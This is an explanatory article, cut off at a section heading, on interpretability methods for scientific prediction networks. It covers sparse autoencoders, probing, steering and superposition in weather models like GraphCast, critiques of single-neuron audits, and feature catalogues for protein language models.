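# Explaining and modifying neural networks that make scientific predictions

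## Scientific prediction networks and the questions asked of them

A scientific prediction network is a neural network that learns from measurements or simulations to predict something about the natural world, such as next week's weather, the next state of a turbulent fluid, or the amino acid missing from a protein. Some of these networks now match or beat the conventional methods of their fields. Training adjusts millions of numbers in a network until its predictions are accurate, so nobody writes the rules it follows or labels what each number does.

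Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside such networks. Researchers developed most of its tools on language models, the networks behind chatbots, and have recently begun applying them to scientific networks. Some want to explain a network, perhaps hoping to learn some science from it. Others want to modify its behaviour so that it forecasts better or designs a protein with a chosen property. A tool that works well for one of these aims may work poorly for the other.

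### What goes in and what comes out

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) studies GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the snapshot six hours later. Each snapshot includes temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at 37 pressure levels. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast by another six hours, so forty steps produce a ten-day forecast. GraphCast learned from 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

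A fluid-simulation model similarly predicts how a fluid changes over time, whether in a tank, a jet or a cloud of gas. It receives recent states of the fluid, given as values such as density, pressure and velocity at each point on a grid, and returns the next state. A conventional solver computes that state by solving the equations of motion in small time steps, and the network usually learns from the output of such solvers.

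A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the twenty common types. A protein language model such as ESM-2 receives this string with some letters hidden and returns a probability for every possible amino acid at each gap. A single-cell model such as Geneformer or scGPT receives a measurement of which genes are active in one cell, and how strongly, and learns by filling in parts of that measurement. Biologists then use the model to sort cells into types or to guess how a cell would respond to the loss of a gene.

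Neutrinos pass through nearly everything. A detector registers one only when it strikes an atom and the resulting particles produce light or electric charge. A neutrino-event model takes a record of where and when this light or charge appeared, and how much, and predicts properties of the event such as the kind of interaction, the energy and the direction of arrival.

### Layers, directions and crowded neurons

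All of these networks pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result on. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one position, such as an amino acid, a gene or a place on the map, is called an activation. GraphCast has 16 layers between its encoder and its decoder, and its internal map has 40,962 points, so each forecast step produces about 655,000 activations.

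The last part of the network, the output head, turns activations into a particular prediction. A neutrino model may have one head for the energy and another for the kind of interaction, both using the same activations. A foundation model, which is trained on broad data and then used for many tasks, can be given a new head for each task. So activations can hold information that a given head does not use.

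In GraphCast, individual neurons, which are single entries of the vector, are very poor detectors of hurricanes. MacMillan and Ouellette scored neurons in the eighth layer as detectors of tropical cyclones using F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best neuron scored 0.01. They then tested combinations of neurons proposed by a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation from a few components at a time. The best combination scored 0.48, so it does detect cyclones, though far from perfectly.

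The idea behind looking for combinations is the linear representation hypothesis. An activation with 500 entries is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies along the hurricane direction, the stronger the hurricane in the network's representation of that place. If concept $i$ has direction $w_i$, of length one, and strength $x_i$, the activation is a sum:

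$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

A feature is a direction proposed as a unit of this kind, and its feature activation is its strength on a given input. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require a feature to predict the concept and causally affect it. Researchers often call a direction a feature before they have checked for the causal effect.

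Why are neurons such poor detectors? Many respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and the favoured explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The price appears when one reads a feature back by projecting the activation onto its direction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the result as

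$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j,$$

which is the true strength plus cross-talk from every other active feature. If only a few features are active at any one time, the cross-talk stays tolerable.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in networks small enough to draw. One network was trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour,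 and the nonlinear step at the output can filter out some of that interference.

It is an open question how far this applies to a network like GraphCast; Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. Even a network with more neurons than features could represent those features along directions that don't align with individual neurons, and GraphCast's uninformative neurons would be equally consistent with this.

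*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three meanings of "linear" in the linear hypothesis: a simple classifier can read a concept from the activation, pushing the activation along a direction changes the output accordingly, and the activation is a sum of such directions. Roughly, probing relies on the first, steering on the second and sparse autoencoders on the third, so success with one method doesn't guarantee success with the others.

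The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a straight direction, looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week as a circle. Seasons and hours are also cyclic, so a weather network could plausibly represent them as circles. According to the survey, a narrower claim still holds up, one that specifies the concept, layer, model and dataset it applies to.

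Whether a probe finds a concept in a network can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a network that had learned the board game Othello. Simple probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent. A physicist might similarly miss velocity by probing for it in the wrong frame of reference.

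### One hurricane, four questions

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in GraphCast whose strength rises wherever there is a hurricane. This leaves four separate questions open, and answering yes to one settles less about the others than one might expect.

To test whether a hurricane can be decoded from a network's activations, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a known quantity from them. They fit the probe on map locations with and without a labelled storm, then check it on storms from other years. If it works, the information is in the activations. But hurricanes come with high winds, low pressure and strong rotation, all of which the input already contains, and a probe might succeed on the rotation alone. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this worry about their own hurricane feature, which might only mark places where vorticity, the local spin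 of the air, passes a threshold.

Information counts as causally used by a network when removing or replacing it changes the output more than matched controls do. For example, one can delete the hurricane component from a weather model's activations (ablation), or swap in activations from a run without the storm (activation patching), and see whether the forecast storm weakens. If deleting a random direction of the same size weakens the storm equally, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the hurricane component in particular.

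Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the answers to these two questions differ in one language model on one task. They took a probe that reads the truth of a statement from the model's activations, broke it down into sparse-autoencoder features, and removed the features in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's true/false answers, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features still flipped more answers than the probe-only features, but the gap narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5 percent.

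Can the network be steered? Steering means adding to the activations, or rescaling them, while the network runs, to push the output in a chosen direction. For example, MacMillan and Ouellette turned up the hurricane feature and obtained a stronger storm in the forecast. According to Zhao, ablation gives evidence about whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, while steering gives evidence about whether it is sufficient in some context. Successful steering doesn't prove that the network normally uses the feature, because the change can work through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. Steering can also fail even though the network regularly uses the feature, because later layers compensate or because the change creates activations unlike any that occurred in training.

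The fourth question is whether what the network learned is true of the atmosphere, whereas the other three concern only the network. If the blending procedure behind ERA5 left a regular quirk around storms, a network could encode the quirk, rely on it and respond to steering along it, even though real hurricanes don't have it.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) write that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". Their starkest example is an experiment in which Vafa and colleagues trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the trajectories accurately, but probing showed that they had not internalised Newtonian mechanics. Posner and colleagues conclude that explanatory structure cannot simply be extracted after training and that the training itself must encourage it, which is the approach they propose. The orbit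 experiment does not establish this conclusion. It shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the true mechanism, but leaves open how often networks do learn it.

### What counts as success

A reasonable standard for an explanation is a tested account of internal variables that predicts new cases. According to Zhao, the account must identify particular components or features, describe how they combine, hold on examples that weren't used to find it, and survive intervention. For the hurricane, this would mean something like identifying the features for warm, moist air and for rotation, showing how they feed the storm feature in a later layer, and then predicting which storms the network will wrongly intensify. A list of features with plausible labels falls well short of this standard. A heat map of the input regions that most affect the forecast also falls well short, because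 it doesn't show what the network does with those regions.

Zhao wants explanations that are faithful to the computation, simple enough for a person to inspect, and broad enough to cover more than the examples that suggested them. These demands conflict. A complete graph of every feature in GraphCast, for example, would be faithful but unreadable. An explanation may also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one direction that controls a behaviour does not show that it is the only one, or that it captures everything the network represents about the concept.

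Modifications are judged by a different standard. They should produce a better or intended output, have acceptable side effects, and offer an advantage over simpler ways of getting that output. Correcting a network that consistently underestimates storms makes its forecasts better, which can be checked against the storms that occurred. Producing a stronger version of a past hurricane on request gives an intended output, not a better forecast, though it may still be useful to someone planning flood defences. In both cases, the predicted weather in distant regions such as Siberia should stay roughly the same.

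Steering should be compared with simpler alternatives. A researcher could instead edit the winds in the starting snapshot, retrain the network on more storms, or run the forecast many times from slightly different starting points and keep the worst outcome. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest steering as a less computationally intensive substitute for the last method, so it is natural to compare the two.

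Being able to explain a network's behaviour does not guarantee being able to modify it, or vice versa. Barez and colleagues stress that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. Conversely, someone can make a forecast storm stronger by adding a steering vector, computed by subtracting the mean activation on calm days from the mean on stormy ones, without knowing how the network forecasts storms.

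### What changes outside language

A researcher who finds a feature in a language model can usually guess a name for it by reading the passages where it is strongest. A feature in the weather model GraphCast appears as a shifting pattern on a globe, which can be harder to name. Fluid dynamicists do not even agree on what makes something a coherent structure in a flow. Competing definitions are based on what the flow carries along together, how compactly the flow can be described, or what helps predict its future. A network could well have a useful internal variable that has no name in any science.

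Outputs are also harder to score than a true/false answer, which either flips or doesn't. A GraphCast forecast has about a million grid points at each level, and nearly any disturbance inside the network will shift many of them slightly. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as an effect (peak wind, central pressure, the storm's track), and random controls become more important.

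In return, science offers checks that text does not. Some come from equations. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward pull of the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the speed of the wind around it, and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. Given the pressure field, one can compute the wind the equation implies and compare it with the forecast wind. The check allows some mismatch because the equation is approximate and the training data are imperfect. ERA5 can depart from hydrostatic balance, the rule that pressure supports the weight of the air above, by on the order of 0.1 kelvin in the middle of the atmosphere.

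Other checks come from measurement. MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature in GraphCast that follows the yearly spread of Arctic sea ice. GraphCast receives no ice data, but they could compare the feature with an independent record of the ice. They note that the match is only a correlation. Where measurement is impossible, researchers can use simulations instead. Nobody knows the true energy of a neutrino that struck a real detector, but physicists who simulate the event set the energy themselves and can compare any internal readout with it.

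However, checking the output against physical laws does not show how the network produced it. A steered forecast may still obey the wind equation because the feature encoded the right physics, or because later layers corrected a crude intervention. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open which of these they observed.

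## How sparse autoencoders extract features

MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's activations without labelling any storms, then checked which of its features corresponded to hurricanes. Training a probe requires choosing a concept first, but a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without one. The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the activations accurately from few features, so researchers still have to check whether a given feature means anything.

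### The algorithm

The first step is to collect activations from one layer of the network. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) did this for SONNY, a small weather model that divides the globe into 7,200 patches. Running SONNY on 500 days of past weather gave 3.6 million activations, each a list of 384 numbers. SONNY's weights stay fixed from here on.

The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes a score for every feature in the dictionary:

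$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned baseline that usually starts near the average activation, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each feature's score up or down. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern to compare with the activation. The next step discards most of the scores. In the TopK version, the $k$ largest keep their values and the rest become zero:

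$$z = \text{TopK}(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, with length one, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the surviving features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Training adjusts all these weights to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small on average. Without the limit on active features, a dictionary with more features than the activation has numbers could copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing.

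Suppose the activation is (3, 1), both biases are zero and $k = 1$. Feature one has direction (1, 0), feature two has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses these same directions to score the activation. Feature one scores 3 and feature two scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the encoder keeps only feature one. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and the error is (0, 1).

An older design, which Cheon's baseline uses, has no fixed $k$. It replaces negative scores with zero (the ReLU function) and adds a penalty on the total strength of all features:

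$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

This also pushes most strengths to zero, but it shrinks the ones that remain. In the example, with $\lambda = 1$, the best strength for feature one is 2.5, although 3 would reconstruct the activation better. TopK avoids the shrinkage because it limits the number of active features without penalizing their strengths.

A fixed $k$ gives every activation the same number of features, though a calm patch of ocean may need fewer than the wall of a cyclone. BatchTopK instead pools the scores from a batch of, say, 1,000 activations and keeps the $1{,}000 \times k$ largest. Complicated places then get more features than simple ones, while the average stays at $k$. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the pooling, so that a feature's strength over Florida doesn't depend on which other places are in the batch.

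Both versions of TopK can leave features unused. If feature two loses to feature one on every activation, the reconstruction error never depends on it, so training never changes it. Researchers call such features dead. A common remedy is an auxiliary loss, which asks the dead features with the highest scores to rebuild whatever the active ones missed:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, \|(x - \hat{x}) - W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}}\|^2$$

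The weight $\alpha$ is small, so this term doesn't interfere with the main task. In the example, the leftover is (0, 1), and the extra term would turn feature two's direction from (0.6, 0.8) towards (0, 1). Feature two could then be selected for other activations, such as (1, 3).

### Choosing the size, the sparsity and the layer

There is no agreed rule for the size of the dictionary. Cheon used 1,024 features for activations of 384 numbers, a ratio of about 2.7. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small with a ratio of 64, or 49,152 features per layer. A small dictionary has to merge concepts, while a large one may split them, for example into separate features for Atlantic and Pacific hurricanes. Zvi reports in *i am the golden gate bridge* that when Anthropic scaled its autoencoders to the language model Claude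 Sonnet, more training compute reduced the error and raised the best number of features. The best size therefore depends partly on the available compute, so it is hard to treat the number of features as a count of the concepts in the network.

Increasing $k$, the number of features that can be active at once, leaves less of each activation unexplained but makes it harder to read. With a large $k$, a person has to interpret a few hundred features at every point on the map.

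People looking for intermediate concepts often start with a middle layer, because early activations tend to stay close to the input and late ones close to the output. The choice of layer may matter less in some networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) mapped single entries of the activations in a small version of GraphCast. The maps after the fourth of its sixteen steps were almost identical to those after the last, once a transformation had put both steps in the same coordinates. They were looking at large atmospheric waves, so the result may not apply to smaller weather systems.

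### Editing a feature without damaging the rest

Suppose a researcher wants to make feature one in the example 50% stronger. Its strength rises from 3 to 4.5, and the decoder returns (4.5, 0). Putting this back into the network would also unintentionally change the second number from 1 to 0. To prevent this, the researcher saves the original error, (0, 1), and adds it to the decoder's output, which gives (4.5, 1).

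In general, if the edit multiplies feature $i$ by $s$, the new activation is

$$x' = \hat{x}_{\text{edited}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (s - 1)\, z_i\, d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ its direction. With $s = 1$ the network runs exactly as before, so any change in the output comes from the edit. If one dropped the error instead, the forecast would change even at $s = 1$, simply because the reconstruction is imperfect. On SONNY, for instance, Cheon's linear autoencoder misses about 13 percent of the variance in the activations.

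The equation also shows that the edit is a form of steering in which the change is proportional to the feature's current activation. Where the feature is off, $z_i$ is zero and the edit has no effect, so multiplying a hurricane feature can strengthen an existing storm but can't create one. Creating one would require adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction.

Keeping the error can make removal incomplete. If the autoencoder captured only part of what the network represents about a hurricane, the rest is in the error. Setting $s = 0$ leaves the rest in place, and the network may go on using it. A weak effect from such an ablation could therefore mean either that the network relies little on what it represents about the hurricane or that the ablation removed too little of it.

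### What the scores measure

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Always guessing the average activation would score 0 percent, and a perfect copy would score 100 percent. Researchers may also replace the real activation in the network with the reconstruction, without adding the error back, and measure how much worse the predictions become. The two measures can disagree because a direction with little variance may strongly affect the output. For example, an autoencoder could reproduce 95 percent of the variation in a weather model's activations and still lose the part the model needs to predict a typhoon's track. A third measure is the share of dead features, which shows how much of the dictionary is unused.

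A dictionary can do well on all three and still have misleading features. Suppose a network has separate directions for warm sea water, (1, 0), and rotating air, (0, 1), and the two nearly always occur together in the training data in a 3 to 1 ratio. With $k = 1$, a feature for warm water alone leaves an error of (0, 1), while one pointing along (3, 1) leaves none. Training will therefore produce the second, although it mixes two things that the network represents separately. Someone looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would see tropical storms and might reasonably call it a storm feature.

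Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular overview, describes a language-model feature that researchers had labelled "God". The feature could also be active on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no apparent connection to God.

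### Different runs, and networks that learned nothing

Separate attempts to extract features from the same network often produce different ones, which suggests that the features are not simply there to be found. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same language model reported different results. That is a second-hand summary, and the teams may have differed in their methods as well as in the random numbers from which training starts. But even runs that differ only in those random numbers may disagree, because different sets of features can reproduce the same activations. For example, with two active features, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the activation (3, 1) at strengths 3 and 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) also reproduce it, at strengths 2 and about 1.41. A varied dataset rules out many such alternatives but rarely all of them, and the starting point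 can determine which one training reaches. A feature that appears in several runs is more likely to reflect something in the network than one that appears once, though a bias shared by all the runs could also produce it.

More worryingly, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights and still obtained features that seemed interpretable. According to a forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* that sums up the replies of several interpretability researchers, the results are valid, but the automatic labelling explains part of them. In such labelling, a language model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly, writes a description and checks how well it fits. Simple features, such as one that is active on a single word, can get high scores this way.

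A random network preserves information about its input, so similar inputs still produce similar activations. Weather data already differ between day and night and between the tropics and the poles, and an autoencoder could recover these patterns from a network that has no forecasting skill. To show that training produced a feature, researchers have to compare the trained network with a random one of the same design, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for GraphCast.

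Features with these problems can still be useful. A direction that appears in only one run may still change a forecast in the intended way, and researchers can check the forecast directly. The problems matter more when researchers use a feature to explain the network, because they are then claiming that the network itself works with that feature.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a network at one point. It doesn't show how a layer got from one state to the next. Transcoders address this by imitating a calculation. A transcoder receives the input to a layer's MLP (the part that multiplies by weights, applies the nonlinear function and multiplies again) and learns to predict the MLP's output through a few active features:

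$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b)\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Replacing the MLP with the transcoder makes the connections between features fairly easy to calculate. Suppose an early feature for rotation adds the direction (1, 0) to the activation, and a later storm feature compares the activation with the pattern (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so each unit of rotation directly adds 0.8 to the storm feature's score. Ignoring any rescaling between layers, this number is the same for every input. With an ordinary autoencoder, there would be an MLP between the two features, and the effect of one on the other would vary with the input.

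In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later layers, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. Goodfire trained a set of these transcoders for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, with 589,824 features across the model's twelve layers.

Transcoders are better suited to explanation than autoencoders because they provide candidate connections between features as well as the features themselves. But a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while computing them in a different way, and small errors can accumulate when transcoders replace many layers at once. Researchers therefore need to test the candidate connections in the original network.

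### A nonlinear version for weather

Cheon's objection to the standard autoencoder is that it treats every feature in the same way: below a threshold the strength is zero, and above it the strength rises in a straight line. Weather often doesn't behave like that. A blocking high, the stationary pressure system behind many heatwaves, may matter only once it is well developed, and its effect may then level off. Cheon's KAN-SAE gives each feature its own learned curve instead:

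$$z_j = \phi_j(a_j), \qquad \phi_j(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{9} c_{jm}\, B_m(t)$$

The $B_m$ are fixed, smooth bumps spread over the range of possible scores, and training sets their nine heights $c_{jm}$ for each feature. The idea comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn such curves in place of ordinary weights. Only the way the encoder sets each strength has changed. The decoder is the same, so the reconstruction is still a linear sum of directions, despite the paper's title.

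Cheon trained both versions on SONNY with otherwise identical settings. KAN-SAE explained slightly less of the variance (84.2 percent, against 86.6 for the linear version) but had more live features, 975 out of 1,024 against 566. Its features also overlapped less. Over Europe, 4.4 percent of its feature pairs had a correlation above 0.3, compared with 11.9 percent for the linear version.

The difference in live features is hard to interpret because Cheon defines "alive" differently for the two models. A linear feature counts as alive if it is ever active, whereas a KAN-SAE feature counts if one of its nine heights exceeds 1.4021. Cheon chose this cut-off to separate two clusters in the data and acknowledges that it needs a better justification. KAN-SAE features were also active on a median of 51 of 53 test days, which doesn't sound very sparse, although a feature could be active somewhere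 on Earth every day and still be selective. Cheon takes the 24 percent lower total strength as a sign that fewer features are active, but many weak features can have the same total as a few strong ones. The linear baseline had neither TopK nor an auxiliary loss, and those might have revived many of its dead features.

The individual cases are more persuasive. One KAN-SAE feature was concentrated over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Its strongest point was 2 degrees from the centre of the event, while the closest match in the linear dictionary was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both dictionaries had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm. These two cases can't show that nonlinear curves are essential, which is the claim in the abstract, but they do show that two dictionaries trained on the same activations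 can differ in whether they have a feature for a given phenomenon.

Cheon also steered SONNY by adding the heatwave direction to its activations during that week. With the largest amount added, the 24-hour forecast was 1.42 kelvin warmer on average over Europe and more than 3 kelvin warmer in parts of France and Spain, with little change elsewhere. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. This shows that the direction can influence the forecast, but Cheon did not compare it with a random direction of the same size. The experiment also provides little evidence about the learned curve, because it added the direction straight to the activations and bypassed the encoder. According to the abstract, steering confirmed the typhoon feature too, but the paper describes steering experiments only with the heatwave feature.

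### Could single neurons be enough?

All of these methods assume that a network's own neurons are too muddled to serve as units of analysis. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, rejected this view in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish that view by co-writing a well-known 2020 paper that presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of unrelated things, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

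Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables, while round shapes suppress it. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi quotes Cammarata's more general explanation, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then extends to related ones. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might take it for an arbitrary mixture produced by superposition.

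His figures come from several audits. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now judges about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, gave roughly 90 percent, but it judged the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range (its "poles") separately.

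The sample of 500 is large enough, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but it is hard to define what counts as one meaning. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools or a looser standard. In the earlier project, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, which was then scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about 0.3 percent. The 1.7 percent figure was already the project's most generous measure, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The new standard allows a main meaning with small offshoots, and Zvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement.

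Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him. He also worries that people can understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that their explanation is complete.

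The objection about definitions is serious because people are good at finding a theme after the fact. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, then explains that all of them come from Italy. An ingenious person could find a theme for many random lists. A description is more credible when it predicts responses to new inputs. The V-shape account does some of this, since the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face, although a detector of animal faces presumably would.

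*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers and found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron seemed to cover. The autoencoders also split some neurons with mixed meanings into parts with clearer meanings. So even if most neurons have one main meaning, a list of what each neuron detects could miss features that the network represents across several neurons.

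It is unclear how much of this carries over to scientific networks. In GraphCast, the best single neuron was nearly useless for detecting cyclones. Tempest and colleagues also found that several of the entries that contributed most to a pattern of atmospheric waves contributed to a pattern of humidity, and one of them, number 360, was often strongly active over most of Africa as well. But all of these are entries in the running total that GraphCast passes from layer to layer, and nothing in the design of such a total makes a single entry a more natural unit than a mixture of several. Cammarata's GPT-2 XL neurons are inside the MLPs, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to develop separate roles during training. GraphCast has MLPs too, so a fair test of his claim on a weather model would start with the neurons there.

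## Catalogues of features in protein and genome models

Features are easier to name in protein models than in weather models because biologists have already labelled many proteins. Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database, records details such as which stretches of a protein form a known domain (a section with its own structure or function), which amino acids bind a metal, and which carry a chemical modification. Researchers can therefore extract features with a sparse autoencoder and look for a label that matches where each one is active.

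### Matching a feature to a label

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) built one of the first catalogues of this kind. They chose a small version of ESM-2 with 8 million weights and six layers, which represents each amino acid by 320 numbers. For each layer, they trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on activations from 5 million proteins. They then ran 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins through the model and compared the features with 433 labels.

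An amino acid either has a label or doesn't, but a feature's activation varies in strength, so Simon and Zou divided each feature's activations by their highest value and counted the feature as "on" above a cut-off. They tried five cut-offs from 0 to 0.8 and kept whichever best matched the labels.

Precision is the share of the "on" amino acids that have the label. Recall is normally the share of labelled amino acids where the feature is on, but this penalises features that are more specific than the label. One feature is active at just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect, but the labelled domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature is on anywhere inside it, which raises the recall to 1. The final score combines the two:

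$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the test proteins contain 100 zinc fingers, small domains that need a zinc atom to keep their shape. A feature activates on 200 amino acids, 160 of which lie inside 60 different zinc fingers. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.69. InterPLM accepts any F1 above 0.5, so it would catalogue this as a zinc-finger feature even though the feature misses 40 zinc fingers.

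With 10,240 features, 433 labels and five cut-offs, there are about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will score well by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction would divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 2 in a billion. Simon and Zou instead required each feature-label pair that scored above 0.5 on half of the proteins to do so again on the other half.

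Testing each feature on both halves of the data reduces the risk of a chance result, but related proteins could still affect the outcome. Proteins come in families that descend from a common ancestor, and Simon and Zou don't mention keeping relatives in the same half. If a family is split across the halves, a feature that only detects that family's typical sequence could pass both times.

### Counts and controls

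Up to 2,548 features per layer passed this test, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. The features covered up to 143 different labels, compared with 15 for the neurons. Simon and Zou take the gap as strong evidence of superposition. These figures are from the preprint; the study later appeared in *Nature Methods*.

The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder. A layer has 10,240 features but only 320 neurons, so in the best result about a quarter of the features matched labels, compared with a seventh of the neurons. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose features best matched the labels, but there was no equivalent selection for the neurons.

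A larger pool of candidates can't be the whole explanation, though. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model, no feature matched any of the biological labels. Hundreds still matched a particular amino acid, such as glycine, but the input already contains that information. Matching against Swiss-Prot therefore distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one, which some automatic labelling fails to do.

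The counts make the names seem more exact than they are. Three features with the same name matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which import nutrients into bacteria. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the feature that scored 0.998 is specific to these receptors, while the other two respond to barrel-shaped proteins more broadly.

Across the layers, Swiss-Prot labels matched fewer than 20 percent of features. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 features, along with the proteins' database entries and the feature's activations. Claude described each feature and then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72, and it barely depended on how well the feature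 matched a Swiss-Prot label. However, Claude could also see the names, families and functions of the new proteins, and it only had to predict how strongly the feature would respond, not where in the protein, so a description that only named the right family could do well.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a catalogue of 16,384 features from one layer of ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion weights. At each amino acid, 64 of these features are active. A team of GPT-5 agents labelled every feature, assigning, for example, 2,984 to binding sites for small molecules and 3,096 to structural motifs. The labels make the catalogue easy to search, but because every feature received one, having a label is not evidence that a feature is meaningful.

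### General features and family features

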